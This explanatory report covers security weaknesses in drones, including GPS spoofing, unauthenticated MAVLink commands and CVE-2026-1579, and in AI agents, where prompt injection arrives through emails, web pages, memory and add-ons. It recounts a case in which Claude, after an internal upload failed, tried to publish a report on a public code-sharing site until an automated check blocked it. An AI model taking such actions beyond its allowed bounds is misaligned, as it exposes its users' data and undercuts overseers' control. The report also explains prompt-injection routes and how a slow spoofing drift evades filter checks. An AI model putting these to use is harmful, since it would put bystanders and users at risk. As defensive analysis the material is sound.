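# Security Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Drones and AI Agents That Could Affect Large Numbers of People

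## How drones and AI agents work, and where an attacker can get in

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board, flown by remote control, by its own software or by a mixture of the two. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks in several steps as well as answer questions. Both take in information from outside, use software to choose the next step, and carry out that step, often before anyone has reviewed it. An attacker who controls the information therefore has some control over what the drone or agent does.

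Security flaws in drones and AI agents can put people other than their owners at risk. A delivery drone flies over bystanders, and an agent with access to one employee's mailbox can read and forward messages from hundreds of other people. Thousands of drones or agents may also fail together (a common-mode failure) because they run the same software, take updates from the same company or navigate by the same satellites. How a flaw reaches people who never dealt with the machine depends largely on which part contains it, so this section first describes the parts.

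### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. It may be a programming error, a missing password check or a radio protocol that doesn't verify the sender. A system is compromised when an attacker can read, steer or disable it. A product can have a vulnerability for years without being compromised, if nobody finds the flaw or nobody uses it. A system's attack surface is all the points where outside data or commands can enter it.

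A known software vulnerability is usually listed in a public catalogue under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Many entries also have a severity score, most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9 or above critical. The base score is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, without an account or a user's help, and can then read secrets, change data or stop the service. It does not account for how many copies of the product are in use or whether people are underneath the aircraft, so a flaw scoring 9.8 in a ground station with forty users may matter less to the public than one scoring 6 in an autopilot used on half a million aircraft.

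### Inside a drone

The autopilot is the onboard computer and software that keep a drone flying and carry out its route. *Basic Concepts*, the introductory manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, lists a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer as the minimum set of sensors. The autopilot can use these to work out the aircraft's orientation, heading and rough height. For automatic flight it also needs a source of global position, normally a satellite-navigation receiver. Most small drones have no second source. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones usually rely on GPS alone to follow their route, stay inside a geofence (a virtual boundary) and return home. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and drone makers cannot fix this weakness.

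A radio link connects the aircraft to the ground station, the computer from which people plan, watch and command flights. Small drones mostly use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, which they share with Wi-Fi, and some use the mobile phone network for flights beyond the operator's sight. In PX4's system, the link carries status reports down and commands up in a message format called MAVLink. An operator can use the link to change settings or replace the whole mission during flight. The desktop version of PX4's ground station program also installs the autopilot's firmware, its built-in software, so an attacker who controls the computer running it may be able to replace that firmware as well as send commands.

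Many drones carry a second computer, the companion computer, which usually runs Linux and handles heavier work such as computer vision and AI models. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot project, states in *Companion Computers* that this computer receives all the MAVLink data the autopilot produces and can control the autopilot. In the typical system PX4 describes, traffic from the ground station and the cloud usually passes through the companion computer too. The computer that runs the drone's most varied software and processes its camera images therefore sits between the outside world and the flight controls. An attacker who takes it over doesn't need to break into the autopilot, because the autopilot already accepts its commands.

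The last part is the server that distributes new firmware, which is on the ground and often belongs to the manufacturer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could gain complete control of a drone by modifying an official update and getting it installed. If the attacker modifies the update on the server, every drone that gets its updates there is a possible target.

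### One delivery flight

Shrestha and colleagues divide a flight into seven phases. The last, an emergency state, can begin during any of the others. The table follows a parcel through a generic flight of this kind. Real operators differ in the details.

| Phase | Outside data that enters | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Address, weather, airspace restrictions | Customer's order, operator's servers, traffic services |
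| System checks | Route, settings, firmware | Ground station, update server |
| Launch | Satellite signals, first commands | Satellites, radio or mobile network |
| Flight and drop-off | Satellite signals, route changes, broadcasts from nearby aircraft, camera images, distance readings | Satellites, operator, other aircraft, whatever lies below |
| Return | Satellite signals, landing instructions | Satellites, ground station |
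| After landing | New software and settings | Ground station, update server |
| Emergency | Whatever inputs still work | Any of the above |

An attacker needs a transmitter within range to interfere with the satellite signal or the radio link, and can affect only the drones in that range. To put something misleading in front of the camera, the attacker has to know where the drone will look. An attacker can target the operator's servers and the update server, which support the whole fleet, from another continent.

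The emergency row shows how the inputs depend on one another. When the command link drops, Sharifi and colleagues note, the drone hovers, returns home or lands, depending on its configuration. It generally uses GPS to return home, so an attacker who jams the command link with radio noise leaves the drone more dependent on GPS, whose signal is unprotected. PX4 has separate failsafes for a lost data link, a lost position, a lost companion computer, a low battery and several other conditions, but the operator can choose the response only to the first one that triggers, and built-in code sets the response to any that follow.

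### Inside an AI agent

There is no settled definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the company that makes the Claude models, defines one for practical purposes as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model at the centre of an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces an output. Its context window is all the input it has at that moment.

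To send an email, the model outputs a request in a fixed form that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient and message. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no further request. This software also holds the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that open the user's mailbox or company database. An attacker could steal any of these, and Microsoft (2026) gives the burden of creating, storing and regularly replacing them as a reason to connect agent platforms without long-lived secrets.

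Memory and add-ons also make an agent useful over time. Memory is a set of notes that the software saves from one session and loads into the context window of a later one. Add-ons, often called skills, give the agent new instructions and tools, and frequently come from strangers.

The main structural difference between a drone and an agent is the agent's context window. A drone receives its inputs on separate channels in separate formats. The satellite receiver supplies a position and cannot pass on an order to open the cargo hatch, so an attacker on that channel can only mislead the autopilot about its location. In an agent, the owner's request, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page all end up as text in the same window, and nothing in their form reliably marks which the model should obey. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text or images where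 a model will read them so that it follows the attacker's instructions.

### One trip, booked by an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to book travel to a conference in Lisbon and mentions that the details are in the organiser's email. Before the model produces anything, the software fills part of the context window with the developer's standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools and some notes from memory. Outside data may already be present. An add-on's maker writes the descriptions of its tools, and a note in memory may repeat something from a web page the agent opened last month.

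The model's first output is a request to search the mailbox. The software logs in with the stored credential and copies the matching messages and their attachments into the context window. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text there by sending a message. The agent then opens the organiser's website, an airline's booking page and a few hotel listings with reviews by unknown guests. Each page adds text that the user did not write and will probably never see. The airline's system takes the payment details and sends back a confirmation, which is also outside text.

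Finally, the agent adds the trip to the calendar, emails the itinerary to two colleagues and saves a note about the user's preferred hotel. A colleague's agent may then read the itinerary, and the note will enter the context window again next time, when nobody remembers where it came from. An attacker can also get in through the model, the surrounding software and the add-ons, since their suppliers can change them through updates.

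The attacker does not need to be near the user, since an email is enough to get text to the model. The damage the model can then do depends largely on which tools and credentials the software gives it. An agent that can search mail but not send it, and has no payment card, is much less useful to an attacker.

### Compromise, malfunction and misuse

When a drone flies over a packed stadium without permission, an attacker may have taken it over (compromise), its compass may have failed (malfunction), or its owner may have sent it there on purpose (misuse). People in the stands cannot tell which, and the authorities may not be able to either. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that authorities can announce temporary no-fly areas around crowds but have few ways to enforce them against a drone that enters anyway, whether its user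 or an attacker is responsible.

An agent's mistake can also look like an attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own offices. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. No attacker was involved, but in a log the attempt would look much like data theft. Misuse by the owner is different again, because an agent that breaks into someone else's network on its owner's instructions is working as intended.

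Malfunctions, compromises and misuse need different remedies, which sometimes conflict. Better parts and more testing reduce malfunctions. Verifying who sent a message and whether a signal is genuine reduces compromises. Measures against misuse have to constrain the owner, for example by letting a regulator override the owner's control of the drone. Attackers could exploit that override too, so it needs at least as much protection as the controls it can overrule.

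Protections designed for malfunctions also tend to be weaker against attackers than they appear. For example, PX4's position failsafe triggers when the quality of the position estimate falls too low. This works for a broken antenna, but a convincing false signal (spoofing) may produce a wrong estimate that still passes the check.

### What autonomy changes

People now check AI agents' actions less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default to approve each action. In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by the 750th session. In August 2026 the company made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic reported that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a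 mode that bypasses permission checks.

How much safety is lost when people stop approving each action is debatable. Most requests are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than beginners, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This works only if someone is watching and can step in before the harm is done. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the typical stretch was still about 45 seconds.

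Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual tool uses by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the tool uses with only a limited view of the customers' systems. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). This is bad for security because complex tasks are also likely to need more tools and wider permissions.

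Autonomy can make drones less vulnerable to jamming. PX4's autonomous modes need no input from a remote pilot, so a drone with its route stored on board can keep flying when someone jams the link, if its owner has configured it to do so. Cameras and distance sensors can help it navigate where satellite signals are missing. But the drone now depends more heavily on its stored route, vision software and updates, and a fleet may have all of these in common. Jamming affects only the few drones within range, while an attack through these shared components might work on every drone with the same software.

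### How many there are

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 424,516 active commercial and other non-recreational small drones at the end of 2025, along with 493,396 certified remote pilots. The FAA's web page *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives a higher figure of 453,635 commercial registrations for November 2025. The page's headline total of 837,513 "drones" is misleading because it includes 371,334 recreational registrations, which count people, each of whom may own several aircraft.

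The FAA has only an estimate of the number of active recreational drones. It gives 1.59 million in its text and 1.55 million in its table, within a range of 0.41 to 1.93 million. The central figure is doubtful because the FAA's stated method, multiplying 296,277 registered owners by 2.8 aircraft each and 26,802 larger owners by 5.0, gives only about 0.96 million. These figures support only a rough total of one to two million small civilian drones in the United States, excluding military drones and most drones under 250 grams.

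Delivery is still a small part of this. Zipline (2026), which began with medical deliveries in Africa, reported 3,000 deliveries a day in May and more than 2.3 million in all. Zipline and Uber aim to reach one million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, over 300 times the May rate (Fortune, 2026). Wing, a rival that delivers for Walmart, aims to have more than 40 million Americans within reach of its service by 2027, according to UAS Magazine's *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*.

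Agents are harder to count, since one person can start dozens and forget them. Microsoft said in November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management system, Agent 365, since its launch in May. That figure includes agents from other companies' platforms, and some of the registered agents may be idle. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports over 30 million paid seats for its Copilot office assistant in July, but a seat is a licence for one person and is a poor guide to how many agents that person runs. In Anthropic's study from early 2026, software development accounted for nearly half of all tool use, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

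## False satellite-navigation and sensor signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from timed signals sent by satellite systems such as the American GPS or the European Galileo. An attacker can interfere with those signals from the ground without access to the drone, its radio link or its owner's computers. The interference also reaches every other receiver in range, including those on airliners.

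### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Engineers call this distance a pseudorange, because the receiver's cheap clock makes it wrong by an unknown amount. For satellite number i:

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b + εᵢ

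Here ρᵢ is the pseudorange, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light, b is the receiver's clock error and εᵢ is noise. A clock error of one millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every pseudorange. The receiver has to solve for x, y, z and b, so it needs at least four satellites. With five or more, it can also check whether the measurements agree on one position. This check exposes a single faulty satellite, but not an attacker who imitates all the satellites with signals that agree with one another.

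Satellite-navigation signals can be imitated because they are weak and most civilian receivers cannot verify where they come from. After travelling some 20,000 kilometres, a GPS signal arrives with around a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt of power, less than the receiver's own background noise. The receiver can detect it only because it has the signal's pattern stored. The civilian patterns are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but they can also be used to build a transmitter that sends false signals.

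Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. The receiver stops reporting a position, so the autopilot can detect the loss and start its failsafe. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, which according to Shrestha and colleagues need only slightly more power than the real ones. The receiver keeps reporting a position, and the autopilot steers by it. If the false position is 50 metres east of the planned route, the autopilot flies 50 metres west to correct the apparent error, and the ground station shows the drone on course. Spoofing can also take a drone across a geofence, because its software checks the fence against the same false position.

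### How the autopilot checks the signal

The autopilot also has gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration hundreds of times a second. The software adds up these readings to predict the drone's position, so small errors accumulate quickly. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared makes the predicted position wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. Satellite positions are noisier from moment to moment, but their errors do not build up.

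Autopilots therefore commonly combine the two with a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts the position from the motion sensors and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the satellite measurement. In one dimension, the fraction is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the expected variance of the prediction and R is the expected variance of the measurement. Before using a measurement, the software can test it. If r is the gap between the predicted and measured positions (the residual), the test value is

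q = r² / (P + R)

In normal operation, q averages 1. If q exceeds a chosen threshold, the software rejects the measurement and can raise an alarm. A threshold of 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, produces false alarms on about 0.27% of normal measurements. At five measurements a second, that is about one false alarm every 74 seconds, which gives designers a reason to set the threshold higher. But a higher threshold also lets an attacker introduce larger errors without having the measurements rejected.

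Suppose P is 1 square metre and R is 3, so K is one quarter, and the receiver supplies one measurement a second. With a threshold of 9, the alarm goes off when the gap exceeds 6 metres. If an attacker suddenly moves the reported position by 20 metres, q is 400 / 4 = 100 and the software rejects the measurement at once.

Now suppose the false position drifts away from the true one by 0.2 metres a second. Each second the filter closes a quarter of the gap between its prediction and the false position, so this gap settles at 0.8 metres, where a quarter of it equals the new drift. Ignoring noise, q then stays at 0.8² / 4 = 0.16. After five minutes the filter's estimate is 59 metres wrong, and the test has not come close to raising an alarm. The motion sensors do not expose the drift because each correction gives the next prediction a false starting point.

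Adding up the gaps over a longer period makes a steady drift easier to detect, because the random gaps mostly cancel out. In this example, a three-standard-deviation test on the running total would detect the drift after about a minute, when the estimate would be 12 metres wrong. But a slower drift takes longer to detect, and over long periods ordinary sensor errors can produce the same pattern.

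Checking the filter's estimate against an independent position works better. Suppose a camera matches the ground against a stored map, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The expected variance of the difference between the position from the camera and the filter's estimate is then about 9 + 1 = 10 square metres, and the alarm goes off when they differ by about 9.5 metres. The drift reaches that point after 50 seconds. A slower drift would take longer to set off the alarm, but would do so at about the same error. The camera therefore limits the error to roughly 10 metres, unless the attacker can mislead the camera too.

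### Early demonstrations

In June 2012, at the US government's invitation, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin tested spoofing on a small helicopter drone at the White Sands range in New Mexico. From a hilltop about 600 metres away, they sent signals that made the hovering helicopter's autopilot register a climb. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The team's later paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), analyses what an attacker needs for such a capture. Taking over the receiver without causing a visible jump requires a good estimate of the drone's position and speed, which was much easier to get in a cooperative test than it would be against a stranger's drone.

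Evidence from real incidents in those years is weaker. Shrestha and colleagues describe Iran's 2011 capture of an American RQ-170 spy drone as a case of jamming and spoofing, which is Iran's account. US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its own control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha and colleagues report only that the South Korean military investigated whether North Korean GPS interference was responsible.

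### Sound and light

An attacker can also disturb the sensors that should provide the cross-check. The gyroscope chips in drones contain a tiny vibrating structure, and sound at its natural frequency can shake it enough to produce false rotation readings. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son and colleagues (2015) played sound at 15 types of gyroscope and found seven susceptible. They then tested two drones fitted with susceptible gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying.

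Some drones hold their position with a downward camera that tracks the movement of the ground. Davidson and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, projected moving patterns of light onto the ground under such drones, and the drones drifted with the patterns. Laser rangefinders measure distance by timing reflected pulses, so false pulses can make them detect objects that are not there. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made a self-driving car's software report a false obstacle in about 75% of attempts. They worked largely with recorded and simulated data, and the rate may not hold against a moving drone.

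Sound and light attacks generally require the attacker to be close to the drone or have a clear line of sight to it, so they are a poor way to affect many drones at once. Interference with satellite-navigation signals, by contrast, can cover a whole region. Printed signs and patches that mislead the vision software are a separate problem, covered later.

### The drones diverted onto NATO territory

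In 2026 Ukrainian attack drones heading for Russian targets repeatedly ended up in NATO countries. On 25 March one hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia, without disrupting the electricity supply, according to OSW's *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that another exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. On 19 May a NATO jet shot one down over Estonia. The next day an approaching drone sent people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, to shelters and closed the city's airport.

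Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the three Baltic countries in all of 2025 and at least 15 in the first five months of 2026. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November and that all three countries told residents to seek shelter. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reported that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said in early December that drones had entered the country's airspace a total of 39 times, on 12 different days, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory.

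There is good evidence of Russian interference in the area. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time of the May shootdown. Lithuania's communications regulator says that Russia increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports the regulator's claim that the antennas reach 450 kilometres, but notes that the agency's official did not explain how it measured the distance. Russia has frequently denied such accusations.

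The Kaliningrad antennas are nonetheless a doubtful explanation for many of the Estonian cases. Narva, on the border that drones pass on their way to the Russian port of Ust-Luga, is almost 600 kilometres from the nearest edge of Kaliningrad. Equipment closer to the Russian targets is a more likely explanation. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified* relays a report from Estonia's public broadcaster in which Ivo Müürsepp, an Estonian university lecturer, describes a network of small jammers, each covering a radius of about 25 kilometres and reportedly mounted on sites such as mobile phone towers.

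Officials and analysts disagree about whether Russia deliberately steers Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, says it does, according to Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters that it has intelligence to this effect, but *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) gives no details. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, calls claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated" and describes navigation errors caused by the disruption as more plausible. The head of Estonia's military intelligence, Ants Kiviselg, took a similar view of an earlier crash in August 2025, attributing the jamming to Russia's protection of its own strategic sites, according to TVP World's *Wreck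 of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia after Russian GPS jamming*.

The mechanics of spoofing support the second view. A transmitter that covers a wide area sends the same false signals to drones with different routes and speeds, so it can easily throw them off course but gives its operator little control over where each one goes. Aiming a particular drone at a particular town would require tracking that drone well and using a method closer to the Texas team's. Russia could do this in some cases, but nobody has published evidence that it has.

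Some of the drones may have strayed for other reasons. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies close to the Baltic border, where Russia is reluctant to shoot, but Ukraine denied it. Herem lists several possible causes, including human and technical errors in setting routes, electronic interference and fire from Russian air defences. He pointed out that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over the period, so the 39 entries are a small share. Russia says the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace, which they and Ukraine deny.

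Even recovered wreckage may not show who was responsible for a drone's path. After the August 2025 crash, Estonian investigators had debris, explosive residue and residents' sound recordings. ComplexDiscovery reports that they concluded the drone was of Ukrainian origin but could not establish whose actions had brought it to Estonia. Prosecutors closed the case that December because further evidence would have had to come from Russia, which was not cooperating.

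### Effects on civil aviation and other bystanders

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports that GPS signal-loss events have increased by 60% since 2023. Careen gives this figure in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* and stresses that airliners have procedures and other means of navigation when GPS fails. The interference mainly adds work for crews and air traffic controllers. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, reports in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) that attacks on aviation's communications systems, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and that the FAA needs to do more to prevent them.

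EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites two older global counts. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

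Interference also occurs far from the front line. On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS for 19 minutes. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis by an aviation data service, places the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel, which would suggest a ship. Aviation24.be's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026) also reported the disruption. HEXBIRD notes that a widely used public map of daily interference showed nothing unusual, so a short event can affect dozens of flights without appearing on such a map.

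The Lithuanian regulator told Reuters that interference degrades mobile phone service near Kaliningrad. In the port city of Klaipėda, online bus timetables stop working when the interference peaks because they rely on GPS to track the buses.

Losing satellite navigation is more serious for a small drone than for an airliner. An airliner has a crew and better motion sensors, and it can use ground-based radio beacons, which IATA wants governments to keep as a backup. Most small drones have only GPS, and a 19-minute outage could last longer than a delivery flight.

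### Defences and their limits

Galileo's free authentication service, OSNMA, has been in operation since July 2025 and offers partial protection against forged signals. The satellite sends a short code computed from its navigation message with a secret key, then discloses the key some seconds later. The receiver checks the code against the message and confirms that the key belongs to a chain it can trace back to Galileo. An attacker cannot compute a valid code before the key is public, and a receiver with a roughly correct clock can reject codes that arrive too late.

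Galileo's authentication service protects the contents of the message, such as the satellite's position, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to estimate its distance from the satellite (the pseudorange). An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The drone also needs a receiver that supports the service, and it gets little protection if its software still accepts unauthenticated GPS signals without comparing them with Galileo's. Authentication does not prevent jamming.

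Several antennas can help against both spoofing and jamming. Real satellite signals come from many parts of the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from one direction, and antennas a few centimetres apart can detect the difference. An array can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. However, arrays add weight and use power, and Sharifi and colleagues judge the arrays and radio electronics needed for this kind of anti-jamming unsuitable for most small drones. A simpler pair of antennas may be enough to detect one spoofer, though an attacker with several transmitters in different places could make the false signals look more like real ones.

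Camera-based navigation is the most promising addition for drones that already carry a camera, because it provides an independent position like the one used in the worked example. It works poorly in darkness, in fog, and over water or fresh snow, where there is little to match against a map. A camera that only measures movement over the ground accumulates errors, though more slowly than the motion sensors do.

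The remaining option is to look for contradictions among readings from the drone's existing sensors. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, trained a neural network to monitor sequences of sensor readings and commands and ran it on a drone's companion computer. It detected GPS spoofing and three other types of attack with 98% accuracy. That figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, and false alarms matter a great deal in daily use. If a detector made one decision a second and wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings, it would raise about 12 false alarms in a 20-minute flight.

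A detector also has to work against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the detector works and keeps the false readings within its limits, as with the slow drift in the worked example. Sharifi and colleagues list spoofing detection for low-cost autopilots as an open problem and note that researchers have no standard benchmark for comparing anti-jamming methods. An alarm is useful only if the drone can then fly or land safely without the satellite signal, which is a separate design problem.

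## Drone radio links that accept commands from anyone

Many drones obey any correctly formatted command they receive, whoever sent it, so an attacker can change a drone's route or switch off its motors by sending a false command. MAVLink, the message format used by the autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot, has an optional check on where messages come from, but drones often fly without it.

The Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that more than 1 million vehicles have used MAVLink. The foundation, which oversees both MAVLink and PX4, is also developing a military version compatible with the civilian one. Some operators protect the link by other means, such as an encrypted radio, so fewer drones than that accept commands from anyone, but nobody knows how many fewer.

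### What a message contains

A message in MAVLink 2, the current version, is at most 280 bytes long. MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* gives its parts in this order:

| Part | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | Shows where a message begins |
| Length | 1 | Gives the size of the content |
| Flags | 2 | Show which optional features the message uses |
| Sequence number | 1 | Reveals lost messages |
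| Sender's numbers | 2 | Identify the vehicle and the component, such as a camera |
| Message type | 3 | Distinguishes, say, a battery report from a command |
| Content | 0–255 | Carries the data or command itself |
| Checksum | 2 | Detects damage in transit |
| Signature | 13 | Shows that the sender holds a secret key (optional) |

The sender computes the checksum by running the message through a fixed formula that gives a 16-bit number. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the two numbers differ. A message that radio noise has scrambled at random has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The calculation also includes a number derived from the definition of the message type, so a drone and a ground station with incompatible definitions will usually reject each other's messages instead of misreading them.

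None of this stops an attacker. The checksum formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone who writes a false command can calculate the correct checksum for it. The last digit of a credit card number similarly catches typing mistakes but doesn't show that the person typing owns the card. An attacker can also copy the real ground station's ID numbers, because the sender fills them in.

### The missing check in PX4

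On 31 March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory about this weakness in PX4. It classifies the flaw, CVE-2026-1579, as missing authentication for a critical function. Unless the owner has turned on message signing, PX4 accepts every type of MAVLink message from anyone with access to the link. One type opens a command shell, a text interface to the autopilot's operating system. Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation reported the flaw.

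An intruder could do nearly everything the operator can. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* lists reading and deleting files, changing any flight setting, replacing the mission, starting or stopping the motors, and ending the flight by crashing the aircraft. An intruder could also send a false battery report that triggers an emergency landing. These are all normal functions of the link, so an intruder doesn't need to find a programming error.

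CISA gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, partly because it treats the link as reachable over a network. That is realistic for a drone on the mobile phone network or one whose ground station relays its messages over the internet, but many small drones have only a short-range radio. The score would have been 8.8 if CISA had assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network. An encrypted radio would keep most outsiders off the link if its key were kept secret.

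The list of affected versions is misleading. The CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) lists only version 1.16.0 SITL, a build that runs the autopilot in simulation on an ordinary computer, and marks other versions as unaffected by default. It may list only that build because it is the one Cyviation tested. PX4's guide describes all MAVLink messages as unauthenticated and unencrypted by default, with no exception for real aircraft. An operator who checked only the version number, and not whether anyone had protected the link, could wrongly conclude that a drone was safe.

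CISA advised operators to keep drones and control systems off the public internet, put them behind firewalls, separate them from office networks and use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection, for remote access. It also passed on PX4's recommendation to turn on message signing for every link except USB. For many operators, this was harder than the "simple configuration change" described in DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns*. PX4 didn't bring its signing into line with the MAVLink standard, so that it works with any ground station that supports signing, until version 1.18. The notes for the *PX4 Dev Call* (2026) of 20 May, seven weeks after the advisory, still list 1.18 as an early test version and 1.17.0 as the latest stable release. Version 1.18 has since become the stable release.

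CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published the advisory. As of 30 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, still showed no evidence of attacks and no attack code in two major public collections. This is only moderately reassuring, because such trackers rely largely on reports and on attacks against internet-connected computers, and a drone takeover from a nearby car park may look like an ordinary crash to the owner.

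### Whose responsibility it is

PX4's maintainers say the open default is intentional, because developers need to connect and test equipment easily. They supply the software to manufacturers and to system integrators, which combine it with a particular aircraft and radio. They hold the integrator responsible for securing the result. ArduPilot likewise makes users responsible for securing the command link, and it treats the autopilot's connections as trusted by default.

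This division of work is reasonable in one respect, because the autopilot's developers cannot know whether a manufacturer will use an encrypted radio, and a second check might add little if it does. However, an integrator who overlooks the guide ships a drone that accepts commands from anyone, and a hobbyist who builds one at home may not realise that they have taken on an integrator's duties. Either drone will keep the default setting unless someone deliberately changes it.

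The weakness was not new in 2026. Marty (2014) presented three attacks on the link between a drone and its ground station in *Vulnerability Analysis of the MAVLink Protocol*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. *CVE-2020-10282 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers the lack of any authentication in MAVLink's first version. CYVIATION's main contribution was to get an official warning issued about a risk that specialists had known about for twelve years, although the company announced its finding as the discovery of a major flaw.

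### How message signing works

Signing depends on a secret key of 32 bytes, which the drone and the ground station both store. For each message, the sender calculates

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

where + means joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the input produces an unrelated result, and there is no known practical way to work back from the result to a random key. The sender adds the link number (1 byte), the timestamp (6 bytes) and the signature (6 bytes) to the message, which makes up the 13 bytes in the table. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the signatures differ.

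The timestamp prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. It counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015, and each message on a link must have a higher value than the last. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* requires the receiver to discard a message if its timestamp is older than that of the previous message from the same sender and link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own. If an attacker records a signed landing command on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday, the drone should ignore it. The attacker can't update the timestamp, because the signature is computed partly from it and would no longer match.

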